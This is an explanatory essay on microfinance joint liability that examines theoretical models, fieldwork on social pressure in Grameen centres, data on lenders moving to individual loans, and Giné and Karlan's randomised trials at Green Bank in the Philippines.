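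De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016), in *Group lending without joint liability*, tried to estimate how much the contract adds. They simulated borrowers who could threaten to end a friendship, and compared joint liability with implicit joint liability, where borrowers help each other by choice. Borrowers were 32.4% worse off under implicit joint liability when the friendship was worth 10% of the loan, but slightly better off when it was worth 50%. On these figures, a lender gains most from requiring joint liability where borrowers know each other but their ties are weak. Because the simulation uses estimated parameters, the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

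Ghatak and Guinnane mention two studies from the 1990s in which groups with closer ties and better information repaid more, but these studies could not separate the effect of joint liability from that of the lender's own monitoring. More recently, repayment improved after a lender in Pakistan adopted joint liability, as it did in the Indian programme that switched.

### Lower interest and protection against bad luck

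Higher repayment helps the lender and can also help borrowers. In the example, the lender collects an average of 99 per loan under individual liability (90% of 110). Suppose this just covers its costs. If joint liability raises repayment to 99%, the lender can cover the same costs by charging 100 instead of 110. The lower charge also makes it easier for partners to cover for each other. A successful woman now has to find 200 for the two loans, so a sanction of just over 50 will persuade her to pay, instead of one of more than 70. If sanctions are too weak and repayment falls to 81%, the lender has to charge about 122. Covering both loans then costs 244, which makes default even more attractive.

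Joint liability also insures borrowers against losing access to credit. Under individual liability, a woman whose business fails gets no more loans, and one borrower in ten fails on each loan. Under joint liability with sanctions, she loses access only if her partner fails too, which happens one time in a hundred. She could expect to take about a hundred loans before losing access, compared with about ten on her own.

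This protection costs her nothing on average. At the lower charge of 100, she pays 100 when both women succeed and 200 when only she does, an average of 99, the same as under individual liability. De Quidt and colleagues therefore expect a non-profit lender to choose joint liability whenever it can cover its costs that way. However, she must occasionally find 200 at once. Stiglitz acknowledged that a bank can bear such risks better than a poor villager, but he thought the villager should bear some of them because otherwise she would have no reason to watch her neighbour.

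A lender might keep the gains from joint liability for itself, particularly if it wanted to make a profit and had no competitors. But it would still have to set its charge low enough that a successful woman would be willing to repay her partner's debt as well as her own. For this reason, De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2012), in *Market Structure and Borrower Welfare in Microfinance*, found that borrowers in their model were never worse off under joint liability than under individual liability. In their simulations, forcing a monopolist to use joint liability when it would have preferred individual liability made borrowers 12% to 20% better off.

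This is probably the best argument for joint liability from the borrower's point of view, though it largely leaves out how unpleasant joint liability is to enforce. Arnold, Reeder and Steger reconsidered Besley and Coate's model in *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* and found that individual loans may win in the market even when group loans have higher repayment and a lower break-even interest rate. They attribute this to deadweight losses, which harm one person without benefiting anyone else.

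Insurance between partners also works badly when they have bad luck at the same time. If both women keep hens and a disease kills all the hens in the village, neither can pay for the other. In the extreme case where the two businesses always succeed or fail together, the lender in the example recovers 90% of its loans under either contract, and joint liability protects nobody. De Quidt and colleagues found in their 2016 simulations that the advantage of joint liability disappeared when borrowers' incomes were positively correlated, because the whole group must repay or default together and the few who succeed can't rescue the rest. Stiglitz asserted, without demonstrating it, that correlated risks would only strengthen his argument, but even if he was right about monitoring, it would not give partners who had all lost their income the money to pay for each other.

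## The case against joint liability, and why lenders moved away from it

In the models that favour joint liability, a borrower repays because her neighbours would shun her if she didn't, so they never have to carry out the threat and it harms nobody. Real borrowers miss instalments for many reasons, and their neighbours do punish them. Borrowers suffer most from this, but lenders had their own reasons for giving up joint liability.

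### Pressure and humiliation

Rahman did fieldwork in 1994 and 1995 in a Tangail village where Grameen had been lending since 1980. A woman named Vanu told him that a woman who failed to pay on time faced abuse from other members and bank staff in front of the whole centre. This also disgraced the men of her household and lineage, because villagers judged a family by the honour of its women. In extreme cases, her peers took her to the bank's office. Vanu had heard that staff at a neighbouring branch had locked one such woman in a room, where she killed herself. Rahman leaves open whether the story is true, but it shows what villagers believed could happen.

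Bank workers said they preferred lending to women because women were easier to trace, came to more meetings and were more disciplined. One worker said that men skipped meetings, argued and sometimes threatened the staff, and that his superiors had told him to stop recruiting men. Social sanctions therefore worked best on the people least able to resist them.

Often these women did not control the money either. Of the 120 women borrowers in the village, 108 said that men in their household had sent them or influenced them to join. Bahar refused until her husband threatened to send her back to her parents' home and marry someone else. Men usually used the loans and gave the women the money for the instalments. Stiglitz's argument for peer monitoring assumes that the woman who owes the debt chooses between the hens and the trading venture. In this village her husband often made that choice,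 and she faced the centre if it went wrong.

Rahman concluded that the pressure women faced at the centre could lead to more violence against them at home. Schuler and colleagues had suggested that the meetings might reduce such violence by making women's lives more visible. Each could be true in some households, and a study of one village cannot settle the question.

Bank staff applied much of this pressure themselves, and Grameen's officers continued to after the redesign banned the guarantee. Rahman's evidence therefore counts against collecting small debts in public at least as much as against joint liability. But joint liability gave a woman's neighbours a financial reason to pressure her too.

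### Reliable borrowers and free riders

Giné and Karlan also suggest that joint liability may discourage reliable clients from borrowing. In the earlier example, two women each owe 110 and each succeeds nine times out of ten. Suppose instead that one woman's business never fails. Borrowing alone, she would pay 110. With a partner who fails one time in ten, she would pay 121 on average and get nothing in return, because she never needs her partner to repay for her.

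If she leaves, the remaining members have to cover for a less reliable group, which gives the next most reliable woman a reason to leave too. Joint liability would then drive away safe borrowers, as a uniform interest rate does. Ghatak would answer that careful women choose each other as partners. This may be true when groups form, but women can stay in a group for years while their businesses and families change. In Giné and Karlan's trial, groups grew larger after the bank removed joint liability, as one would expect if some women had been avoiding it.

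Other women may default because they expect their partners to pay. A woman borrowing alone who pretends that her business has failed saves 110 but loses future credit worth 150. Under joint liability, her partner pays both debts, so she saves the 110 and keeps her future credit. Only her neighbours can stop her, by finding out that she had the money and punishing her.

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, studied cooperation among jointly liable borrowers in Sierra Leone over five years. They trace a key part of its long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour that change systematically over time, rather than to calculated free riding. If they are right, a lender cannot solve the problem just by making the punishment larger than the gain from cheating, because some of the people who stop contributing aren't weighing one against the other.

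### When one loan outgrows the others

Joint liability suits women who borrow similar amounts. Suppose one of the two women expands her business and now owes 330, while her partner still owes 110. Her future credit is also worth three times as much to her, or 450. Each woman has a 9% chance of succeeding while her partner fails, and she then pays her partner's debt. She also has a 9% chance of failing while her partner succeeds, and her partner's payment then saves her future credit.

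| | Average cost of covering her partner | Average value of the future credit her partner saves |
|---|---|---|
| Either woman, when both owe 110 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| The woman who owes 110, when her partner owes 330 | 29.7 | 13.5 |
| The woman who owes 330, when her partner owes 110 | 9.9 | 40.5 |

When the loans are equal, both women benefit from the guarantee. Once the loans differ in size, the small borrower is worse off with it and would refuse it, while the large borrower would want to keep it. If her partner failed, the small borrower would also have to find 440 at once for the sake of a loan of 110.

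A lender can avoid this by holding back the woman whose business is growing, but she is probably the client it most wants to keep. Or it can give her an individual loan, as BancoSol did and several Indian lenders now do. *Group Lending Versus Individual Lending in Microfinance* presents a model in which the choice between group and individual loans depends on loan size, competition and the lender's own borrowing terms. Loan size matters partly because a lender can more easily afford to monitor larger loans itself.

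*Efficiency Drivers of MFIs* (2009) reports that young lenders doubled their average loan over three years, while mature lenders increased theirs by about a quarter. These averages do not show how much loan sizes diverged within a group, but the average is unlikely to double unless some women's loans grow much faster than others'.

Theory also gives some support for making large loans individually. *The Distributional Implications of Group Lending* (2010) models borrowers who could repay but may choose not to, and finds that without social sanctions the largest loans are made under individual contracts. It also concludes that joint liability by itself cannot bring credit to people banks do not already serve. De Quidt and colleagues note that the larger the loan, the stronger the social ties a woman needs before she will pay for her partner. But they also cite a 2013 paper by Baland and colleagues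 arguing that joint liability serves wealthier borrowers better, so economists do not fully agree about whom it suits.

### Asking neighbours for reports

Joint liability makes neighbours pay for each other's defaults so that they will act on what they know about each other. A lender could also ask them for that information. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (Rai and Sjostrom, 2004) studies loans with cross-reporting, in which borrowers report on one another to the bank.

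Suppose one woman in a pair can't repay because her business has failed. The bank sees only the missing payment, so under plain joint liability it cuts off both women, whether the partner refused to help or had nothing to give. If the bank instead asks each woman how the other has done, a practice called cross-reporting, the woman whose business failed can report that her partner has the money, if she does. The partner then has more reason to help, and the bank can be lenient when both businesses have failed. Rai and Sjostrom found that cross-reporting strengthens the bargaining position of borrowers whose businesses fail. In the working paper that preceded the article, they also found that it leads villagers to help each other repay without large punishments for default.

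According to a 2002 summary, the mechanism in *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* keeps joint liability and combines it with borrowers' reports. Neighbours would still pay for one another, but the lender could rely less on harsh punishment.

The mechanism still works if two women agree on a story to tell the bank. Their reports matter because villagers usually cannot make binding agreements that cover everything that might go wrong. If they could, ordinary individual or joint liability loans would work just as well, much as Ghatak and Guinnane found for two women who share everything they earn.

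Borrowers might not want to report on each other, however, because they have to go on living next to the people they report. The Grameen members whom Helen Todd observed kept what they knew from the bank, but nobody had offered them a reason to share it, so this is weak evidence against a scheme designed to give them one. The same summary predicts that copies of Grameen that use joint liability without reporting will probably fail. Unless the talk at centre meetings counts as reporting, that looks too pessimistic, because for years before 2010 Indian lenders collected nearly everything they were owed.

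### How far joint liability has declined

Until recently, the evidence that lenders were abandoning joint liability came mostly from a few famous cases. De Quidt and colleagues looked for a wider trend in MIX Market, a website that collects financial reports from microfinance lenders worldwide. Among 583 lenders that reported their lending methods at least twice between 2008 and 2014, the share of loans with individual liability rose by roughly five percentage points, or less than a point a year. Individual loans already made up about 70% of the total in 2008.

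Different lenders reported in different years, so a simple average could have risen just because the set of lenders changed. De Quidt and colleagues avoided this by measuring how each lender's share changed over time, so their figure leaves out the effect of new lenders. If most newcomers offered only individual loans, the worldwide share rose more than five points.

The data also start late. Grameen, BancoSol and ASA had all made their changes by 2008, so the five points measure what happened after the best-known moves away from joint liability.

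A more serious problem is that MIX Market did not record joint liability separately. It classed a loan as a group loan if the group affected any aspect of it, such as its size, approval or guarantee, and De Quidt and colleagues counted all group loans as joint liability. A lender that abolished the guarantee but still used groups to approve loans would therefore show no change, so the true decline could be larger. But a lender that had never enforced its guarantee and then stopped using groups would count towards the decline, although its borrowers' liability had hardly changed.

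Their main estimates use 548 lenders, about a quarter of those that reported anything to MIX Market in these years. These lenders accounted for around 30% of the value of all the loans. Non-profits made up 60% of this sample, compared with 49% of all the lenders.

The series is difficult to extend past 2014, partly because MIX Market has since restricted access to its data and charges for some reports. Later evidence comes from single countries and is mixed. China's largest microfinance lender converted a large share of its joint-liability loans to individual ones, particularly in the south, while most Indian lenders have kept their groups.

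### Competition and profit

De Quidt and colleagues attribute part of the decline to commercialisation, by which they mean more competition between lenders and more for-profit lending. Between 1999 and 2009, the average number of microfinance lenders in a country roughly doubled, and the share operating for profit rose. Donors had encouraged commercialisation since the 1980s by pressing lenders to cover their own costs and attract private investors.

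A simplified version of their model uses the same two women. As before, a non-profit lender needs to collect an average of 99 per loan. It can charge 100 under joint liability because a woman will pay 200 for both loans to avoid losing 230, which includes 80 from sanctions. If a rival lender opens nearby, losing the first lender costs her only 115. Adding the 80 from sanctions, she will pay no more than 195, so the first lender has to switch to individual loans at 110.

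A lender that wants to make a profit charges as much as borrowers are willing to repay. Suppose it works in a village with closer ties, where sanctions are worth 100. It can charge 150 on an individual loan and collect 135 on average, because 90% of these loans are repaid. Under joint liability, a woman must be willing to pay twice the charge, to cover her partner's loan as well as her own. She will pay at most 250, so the lender can charge only 125 per loan. It collects about 124 on average, because 99% of the loans are repaid. The lender therefore chooses individual loans, even though fewer of them are repaid.

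Competition has the opposite effect on this lender. When the rival arrives, the most the lender can charge falls by 35, to 115, on an individual loan, but by only 17.5, to 107.5, on a joint liability loan. It now collects an average of about 104 from individual loans and about 106 from joint liability loans, so it switches to joint liability.

The model therefore makes three predictions, which de Quidt and colleagues tested on the MIX Market data.

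| Prediction | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Non-profits use joint liability more than for-profit lenders | Supported: individual loans were about 10 to 20 points lower as a share of non-profits' lending |
| For-profit lenders use joint liability more as competition rises | Supported: individual loans fell by about 6 to 8 points for each standard deviation of extra competition |
| Non-profits use joint liability less as competition rises | Not supported: the effect was close to zero |

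De Quidt and colleagues had no direct measure of competition between microfinance lenders, so they combined the number of bank branches, the number of cash machines and the amount of credit in each country's economy. They reasoned that a defaulter can more easily find another lender where finance is more developed. This measure is rough, because a village woman who defaults may not be able to get a loan from a commercial bank. They acknowledge that they cannot cleanly identify cause and effect, and they avoid strong claims about the size of the effects.

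The result for for-profit lenders is the most persuasive, because it goes against the general trend and few other theories would predict it. It is also a problem for the overall explanation. If competition makes for-profit lenders use more joint liability and hardly affects non-profits, it should have reduced individual lending, which instead rose by five points.

The growth of for-profit lending does not explain the gap either. The proportion of lenders operating for profit rose by less than ten percentage points between 1999 and 2009. Even if the share of individual loans was 20 points higher at for-profit lenders than at non-profits, this growth would add less than two points to the worldwide share. It would add almost nothing to the measured five-point rise, which compares each lender only with itself, because few lenders changed their status. Commercialisation may have mattered more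 if for-profit lenders grew much faster than the others, but the rise within existing lenders needs another explanation.

There is some separate evidence that competition weakens borrowers' reasons to repay. De Quidt and colleagues cite a 2005 study by McIntosh and colleagues, in which growing competition between lenders in Uganda made repayment worse. McIntosh and colleagues attribute this mainly to clients borrowing from several lenders at once, as happened at BancoSol, rather than to borrowers caring less about losing any one lender.

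### What lenders learn as they get older

The main alternative explanation is that lenders need joint liability less as they gain experience. Ahlin and Suandi (2019), in *A Matter of Experience?*, found that lenders' growing experience explains any move away from group lending better than a general trend over time does. A new lender knows little about its clients and has to rely on what their neighbours know. After ten years, it has repayment records and officers who know the village, and can judge many borrowers itself. *Efficiency Drivers of MFIs* likewise found that older lenders were more efficient, partly because they understood their clients better.

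This explanation fits the measured decline better than commercialisation does, because it explains why the same lender would change its methods from one year to the next. It also fits the Indian companies that start with group loans and then offer individual loans to women who have repaid.

But age is hard to separate from time. A lender founded in 1995 was 13 years old in 2008 and 19 in 2014. If it made more individual loans by 2014, the cause could be its own experience or a change across the industry. Ahlin and Suandi dealt with this partly by dividing lenders into five age bands and assuming that age matters only when a lender moves from one band to the next. Because lenders change bands in different years, they could estimate the effect of age separately. Their estimate depends on that assumption, and de Quidt and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary. The two papers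 also don't confirm the trend independently, because both use lending data that Ahlin and Suandi collected.

Ahlin and Suandi also found that lenders use groups more in countries that are poorer or growing slowly. One possible reason is that loans grow with incomes, so some women outgrow their groups and lenders can afford individual visits. If so, joint liability remains useful for first loans to very poor people, even if a lender's long-standing clients no longer need it.

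### Whether joint liability failed

Borrowers' dislike of joint liability is probably the most common explanation for its decline. De Quidt and colleagues object that dislike can only explain a trend if it has grown, and they know of no attempt to measure it. But women who had always disliked joint liability could act on it once another lender offered them individual loans. In that case, for-profit lenders should have moved away from joint liability as competition increased, and the data show the reverse.

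Borrowers also don't always prefer individual loans. In *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up*, Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas argue that cautious borrowers who value a long relationship with their lender may want joint liability more, because it makes them less likely to lose access to credit. Evidence from a randomised trial in Mongolia supported this.

A lender's decision to drop joint liability is therefore poor evidence that joint liability had stopped getting loans repaid. In the example above, the for-profit lender drops it because it can charge more on individual loans, even though joint liability would raise repayment from 90% to 99%. An older lender may drop it because its own officers can now do the monitoring, and a lender whose clients' businesses are growing may drop it to keep the best clients.

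Joint liability failed some borrowers, particularly women who were humiliated over money their husbands had spent, and it could not prevent the mass defaults in Andhra Pradesh. But its worldwide decline is better evidence that it stopped suiting many lenders than that it never worked. To find out how much the guarantee contributed to repayment, a lender would have to remove it and change nothing else.

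## What happened in the Philippines when joint liability was removed

In August 2004, Green Bank of Caraga, a for-profit rural bank in the Philippines, began converting a randomly chosen half of its lending centres on Leyte to individual liability. Members of those centres still met every week and paid in front of one another. A year later the bank started a separate trial in villages where it had never lent, randomly assigning each village a type of liability. Giné and Karlan, who worked with the bank on both trials, published the final results in 2014. Their earlier working papers differ from that article in a few places that affect how much the trials can prove.

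### How the bank ran the trials

The bank's programme in Leyte lent to women who ran small businesses. A centre usually started with 15 to 30 women from one village, divided into groups of five. A first loan was between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos (about $18 to $90) at 2.5% interest a month, and the borrower repaid it weekly over 8 to 25 weeks. Each woman co-signed the loans of the other four in her group.

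In the converted centres, members no longer co-signed one another's loans or had to cover one another's missed payments. The bank also moved their shared savings into personal accounts. Members had been paying 20 pesos a week into two shared funds, one that covered arrears within the group and one that mainly paid for the centre's meeting hut and events. They now paid the 20 pesos into their own accounts. Conversion therefore removed a small pool of shared collateral as well as the guarantee, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

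Everything else stayed the same, including the interest rate, the compulsory personal savings and the future-credit incentive. The bank did not tell members they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to think that poor repayment would bring the old rule back. A group could have objected and kept joint liability, but none did, and the researchers often saw members clap at the news.

The bank converted the centres in three waves. It started with 11 in August 2004, one for each of its credit officers on the island, because the officers refused to take responsibility for more until they saw that borrowers were still repaying. It added 24 centres in November and 45 in May 2005, for a total of 80 out of 169. Giné and Karlan followed all of them until May 2007, long enough for a woman who borrowed continuously to take nine loans.

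For the trial in new areas, officers from eight branches listed 124 villages that looked suitable for lending. A random draw assigned 43 to joint liability, 41 to individual liability, and 40 to what Giné and Karlan called phased-in individual liability, in which a woman would be jointly liable on her first loan and individually liable once she had repaid it. They hoped that this would lead neighbours to screen one another at the start without having to guarantee one another for years.

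The officers opened centres in only 68 of the 124 villages. They rejected the rest mainly because few women there were interested, or because they were worried about default or safety. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, mistakenly gives 68 as the number of villages in the random draw, while Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines* correctly gives 124. The difference matters because the draw made the 124 villages comparable, but the officers then chose which 68 to enter, and they may have been choosier where loans would have no guarantors.

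### Whether borrowers still repaid

The best test in Leyte covers the 3,285 women who were already borrowing when the trial began. On average, they left 0.2% of their balance unpaid on the day a loan fell due. In their 2009 working paper, Giné and Karlan estimated that individual liability lowered this share by 0.034 percentage points, plus or minus 0.047, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.081 points to a rise of 0.013. On an average loan of about 6,800 pesos, that rise is less than one peso. The 2014 article has a rougher estimate, a fall of 0.1 points plus or minus 0.2, which allows for about 7 more pesos unpaid, or 13 US cents, so the bank lost almost nothing on either estimate.

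Giné and Karlan also counted the loans on which a woman still owed anything 30 days after it was due. In 2009 they estimated a change of -1.058 points, plus or minus 3.218, or between about 4.3 fewer late loans in every hundred and 2.2 more. Only about three loans in a hundred were this late, so the trial can't rule out a rise of two-thirds. The 2014 article narrows the margin to 2.2 points, but its text gives a fall of 1.1 points and its table a rise of 1.1. If the table is right, the number of late loans could have doubled. The finding of no change is precise for the amount of money unpaid, but not for the number of women who paid late.

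The two measures can differ this much because late borrowers usually owed very little. About 4.5% of loans had something outstanding on the due date, but this came to only 0.2% of the money, so a typical late borrower still owed roughly a twentieth of her loan. The amount owed matters to the bank's income, but the number of late loans is at least as relevant to whether joint liability makes women pay on time.

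The table uses figures from the 2014 article. Changes are in percentage points, and the margins are 95% ranges calculated from the article's standard errors.

| Borrowers | Measure | Average | Change under individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyte, existing clients | Share of balance unpaid when due | 0.2% | -0.1 ± 0.2 |
| | Loans with anything unpaid after 30 days | 3.1% | +1.1 ± 2.2 (-1.1 in the text) |
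| | Share of weekly instalments missed | 7.5% | +0.5 ± 2.7 |
| Leyte, new clients | Share of balance unpaid when due | 0.8% | -0.2 ± 0.2 |
| | Loans with anything unpaid after 30 days | 12.9% | +2.5 ± 3.5 |
| | Share of weekly instalments missed | 6.9% | +0.5 ± 1.2 |
| New villages | Share of balance unpaid when due | 2.3% | -0.5 ± 1.2 |
| | Loans with anything unpaid after 30 days | 6.8% | -1.8 ± 2.7 |
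| | Share of weekly instalments missed | 9.8% | -0.4 ± 3.1 |

Loans in Leyte became smaller after the conversion, and smaller loans are easier to repay, which might have hidden some harm. Giné and Karlan therefore looked separately at 2,985 loans that women had taken out before their centre converted and finished repaying afterwards. These women learned after borrowing that nobody else would have to cover their missed payments. If joint liability had been their only reason to repay, many of them should have stopped. But almost none owed anything 30 days after the due date, in either kind of centre.

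Borrowers in the new villages left more than ten times as large a share of their balance unpaid as the existing clients in Leyte did. There was more default to prevent there, but joint liability doesn't seem to have prevented any. Repayment was also no different under phased-in individual liability. On second and later loans, women with individual liability were 3 percentage points less likely to owe anything after 30 days, but Giné and Karlan give this little weight because it was the only significant result among many tests. The comparison covers only the 68 villages that the officers chose to enter. In the individual liability villages, 46% of business owners had said they wanted to borrow, compared with 39% in the joint liability villages, so the two groups probably differed slightly.

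### Growth, drop-out and the survival of centres

Individual liability attracted more women. A converted centre in Leyte gained about 0.8 more new borrowers every three months than it otherwise would have (the average was 2.5) and had about three more active borrowers (the average was 15). But loans to existing clients shrank by 925 pesos, or about 14%, and loans to new clients were smaller by a similar proportion. The total amount lent per centre did not change detectably, so Giné and Karlan concluded that the bank's profits were unaffected.

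There are several possible reasons for the smaller loans. Poorer women might have joined, officers might have become more cautious, or women might have wanted smaller loans without partners to help in a bad week. The officers denied restricting anyone's loans. They said that personal savings now built up faster and that women withdrew them when a loan ended, which reduced how much they could borrow next time. In a survey, women in converted centres were no more likely than women in other centres to complain that their officer had refused them a larger loan. The officers' explanation is plausible, so the change in savings rules, rather than the end of joint liability, may have caused the smaller loans.

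Loan sizes within a centre varied about as much after conversion as before, and in the new villages they varied less under individual liability than under joint liability. The earlier example of two women owing 110 and 330 might lead one to expect more variation, since the small borrower no longer had to guarantee the large one. Either women with growing businesses were rarer than that example implies, or joint liability had not been holding them back at this bank.

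*Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (Giné and Karlan, 2008) found that, at any given time, an existing client was about 12% more likely to stop borrowing if her centre had converted to individual liability. The increase came from women with larger loans, who became 25% more likely to leave. This may be because they were the ones who gained from the guarantee. New clients who joined converted centres, and so never expected a guarantee, were 14% less likely to leave than new clients elsewhere. Drop-out is an ambiguous measure, though, because some women leave when they no longer need credit.

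Some existing clients apparently missed joint liability, despite the applause at the announcement. In villages where the only rival lenders were charities that used joint liability, women in converted centres were 6 percentage points more likely to have a loan from one of them, compared with an average of 11%. Where the only rivals were cooperatives offering individual loans, women in converted centres were 5 percentage points less likely to borrow from them, although this difference could be due to chance.

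Converted centres were also less likely to dissolve. By May 2007, about 32% of them had dissolved, compared with 42% of the others. After allowing for differences between officers, Giné and Karlan put the reduction at 13.7 percentage points. J-PAL reports this as a 37% reduction, relative to the average dissolution rate for all centres. Lenders care about dissolution because groups often break up after two or three years.

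It is also one of the less certain results. The margin is about 15 points either way, so the data don't quite rule out no effect. Giné and Karlan estimated that the probability of a centre dissolving in any three-month period fell by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the new villages, centres with individual liability were 15.5 points more likely to dissolve than those with joint liability. That difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that individual liability keeps centres going.

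### What members stopped doing for the bank

In November 2005 the researchers asked women in Leyte about the other members of their centre, to test whether they had stopped monitoring one another. Women in converted centres were as good as those in unconverted centres at naming another member's business and at saying whether she had recently missed a payment, but worse at saying how many payments she had missed. The average answer was wrong by about two-thirds of an instalment, and conversion increased the error by 0.09 of an instalment among existing clients and 0.26 among new ones. Conversion also made new clients 6 percentage points less likely to predict correctly who would miss a payment in the next three months.

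These differences are modest and have two possible explanations. Members may have stopped watching each other, or they may previously have known about missed payments only because they had to help cover them. The survey also measured knowledge of payments, whereas Stiglitz's argument was about whether women buy hens or try the trading venture. On that question, Giné and Karlan found no difference in the kinds of business women ran or in how much their weekly sales varied. They regard both as crude measures of risk, but neither suggests that joint liability had been keeping women out of risky ventures.

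Centres also became less strict. Fines for lateness, absence and missed payments fell by about a fifth. Spending on Christmas parties fell by more than half, but this probably has little to do with liability, because the shared fund that had paid for centre events no longer existed.

The evidence that members helped each other less is weaker than it first appears. Giné and Karlan report that members became less likely to make side-loans to help one another repay, but they measured this by whether a woman had ever lent to another member outside the bank's programme. That share rose by about 5 percentage points over the year in centres that kept joint liability and by less than 1 point in converted centres, so it fell only relative to the centres that kept joint liability. There was no clear change in whether women said they had voluntarily helped another member repay the bank. Because the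 researchers tested many outcomes and several of these results are borderline, a few may be due to chance.

Repayment worsened after the conversion among women with few ties to the rest of their centre. To measure ties, a surveyor at a meeting in each centre asked one woman at a time to stand, and the others raised their hands if they were related to her, bought from her, had lent her money and so on. The unpaid share of the balance rose by about 0.9 percentage points for women with no such ties, but there was no increase for women with ties to about three-quarters of the centre. This fits well with De Quidt and colleagues' simulations, in which joint liability adds most where ties are weak.

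Giné and Karlan offer two explanations. Women with many ties may have more to lose by defaulting in public, in which case social sanctions still worked without joint liability. Or they may be more trustworthy, which would explain both their friendships and their repayment. The ties that predicted who would default were mostly practical ones, such as buying from a woman. Ties of trust, such as lending her money or asking her advice, did not predict default, which fits neither explanation well.

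Members also changed whom they invited to join. Existing members of converted centres knew newcomers better than existing members of other centres knew theirs, although economists had expected joint liability to make women choose partners they knew well. Giné and Karlan suggest that women had avoided inviting close friends and relatives because they might have to punish them for defaulting, and felt free to invite them once that risk was gone. This explanation suggests that knowing someone well can be a reason not to guarantee her loan. It is compatible with Ghatak's argument that safe borrowers choose safe partners, because a close friend may be a bad risk.

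There are signs that reliable women had also been staying away. The researchers asked women how often they had struggled to make a payment in the previous three months, including payments they eventually made. New clients in converted centres reported fewer difficulties than new clients elsewhere, while existing clients in the two kinds of centre gave similar answers. The difference between new clients would have arisen by chance about one time in ten, or one in thirteen after a correction, so it is suggestive at best. The researchers found no similar influx of unreliable clients.

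### Who took over the work

If neighbours monitor less and repayment doesn't fall, the lender may be doing more to get loans repaid. There are some signs of this in Leyte. Among women who had left the programme, those from converted centres were less likely to have been forced out by other members and more likely to have been forced out by a credit officer. Officers earned a bonus for high repayment, so they had their own reason to remove defaulters.

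But this did not take the officers significantly more time, according to diaries they kept of one week's work. Collecting repayments took about two and a half hours a week per centre under either rule. The officers spent slightly less time chasing late payers in converted centres, although that difference is only borderline significant. The estimate for collecting repayments is imprecise enough that the diaries could have missed an increase of about 20 minutes a week.

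In the new villages, officers spent about 90 more minutes a week on repayment at each centre with individual liability than at each centre with joint liability, compared with an average of 108 minutes. This includes preparing for meetings, travelling to them, holding them and handling the money. Giné and Karlan note that each officer managed 10 to 15 centres, so an officer whose centres all had individual liability would need another 15 to 22 hours a week, about half a full-time job. The diaries cover only 44 centres, and the true difference per centre could plausibly be as low as 20 minutes or as high as 160.

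In 2009, Giné and Karlan acknowledged that repayment in the new villages may have been the same because officers worked harder where there was no guarantee. If so, the trial would show that officers can replace joint liability, but not that they can do so at no extra cost. In their 2014 article, they conclude that joint liability looks more profitable in new areas. J-PAL's statement that the bank's overall profitability did not change is therefore a fair summary only of the Leyte trial.

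The most likely reason for the difference is that the Leyte centres were already established. Their members had repayment records and were used to paying every week, and the officers knew them. An officer in a new village starts without any of this, which fits Ahlin and Suandi's finding about experience. Phasing in individual liability looks attractive for new villages, since the centres that did so took only about 13 more minutes a week than centres with joint liability, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

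The officers also told the researchers they were reluctant to open centres without guarantors. The bank entered 27 of the 43 villages assigned to joint liability (63%), 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability (56%) and 18 of the 40 assigned to phased-in individual liability (45%). After Giné and Karlan adjusted for other differences, a centre was about 5 percentage points less likely to open under individual liability than under joint liability, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Under phased-in individual liability it was 17 points less likely to open, and that result is better established.

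That is hard to reconcile with the officers' explanation. A phased-in centre has guarantors for every first loan, so an officer who feared lending without guarantors should have worried less about it than about a centre that never had them. Perhaps officers disliked a complicated product, or thought they would have trouble collecting once the guarantee ended. Whatever the reason, the bank expanded more slowly where it offered something other than joint liability. If the villages it never entered are counted as having no borrowers, the average village assigned to phased-in individual liability had about seven fewer active borrowers than one assigned to joint liability. Giné and Karlan could not tell whether the officers' caution was justified, because nobody can observe how borrowers in the villages the officers turned down would have repaid.

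### How strict the old rule was

What the trials can show depends on how strictly Green Bank had enforced joint liability beforehand. In their 2006 and 2008 working papers, Giné and Karlan stated that the bank enforced its rule. From 2009 on, they instead described enforcement as up to the officers. In every version, they reported that the bank was already giving new loans to women in good standing while other members of their groups were in default.

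In practice, then, a reliable woman at Green Bank did not lose her next loan because of her neighbour. The threat of such a loss drives both the good and the bad effects of joint liability in Besley and Coate's model. Members of unconverted centres only had to co-sign and contribute, so the trial removed a mild form of joint liability. A strict form might have had larger effects, good or bad.

The repayment records also suggest that the rule was mild, since women were clearly not covering every missed payment. In August 2004, when every centre still had joint liability, 48% of borrowers had missed at least one full weekly payment on their current loan. If partners had reliably made up each shortfall at the meeting, there would have been very few missed weeks. The rule evidently had some force, because members were better informed and stricter with fines where it remained.

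The existing clients in Leyte had also joined under joint liability. Ghatak argues that joint liability works by keeping out risky borrowers. If he is right, removing it after those borrowers have been kept out should make no difference, so the good repayment of these women is not evidence against him. The newer clients are a better test, and they did not default significantly more either. But they were joining centres with established habits of repayment, which Giné and Karlan suggest they may have picked up from older members.

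The trial in the new villages avoids this problem, because its women knew from the start which contract they were getting. But the bank's officers also screened applicants, visiting each one's business or home and estimating what she could afford to repay. They could have turned away risky applicants whom a group might have rejected. A lender that didn't make these visits would depend more on its groups to screen applicants.

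In both trials, women also continued to repay at public meetings. Officers stopped going through the list of defaulters in converted centres, but everyone could still find out who had paid. A woman who might later want to borrow from a neighbour had reason to protect her reputation. She also had compulsory savings that the bank could use to cover her debt. The trials measure only what joint liability adds to these incentives, and they don't show how individual loans would perform without meetings.

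The officers may also have made the comparison less clear, because each officer in Leyte handled both converted and unconverted centres and may have treated them similarly out of habit, much as Grameen's officers did after the redesign. The researchers made surprise visits to check that the two kinds of centre were following different rules, but they couldn't check how hard an officer pressed his clients. However, the applause, the lower fines and the reduced knowledge of missed payments indicate that members in Leyte noticed the change.

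Green Bank was one lender in a few parts of the Philippines, and other lenders have had different results. It was also willing to experiment, which may mean that it was better managed than most and better able to adapt to either joint or individual liability.

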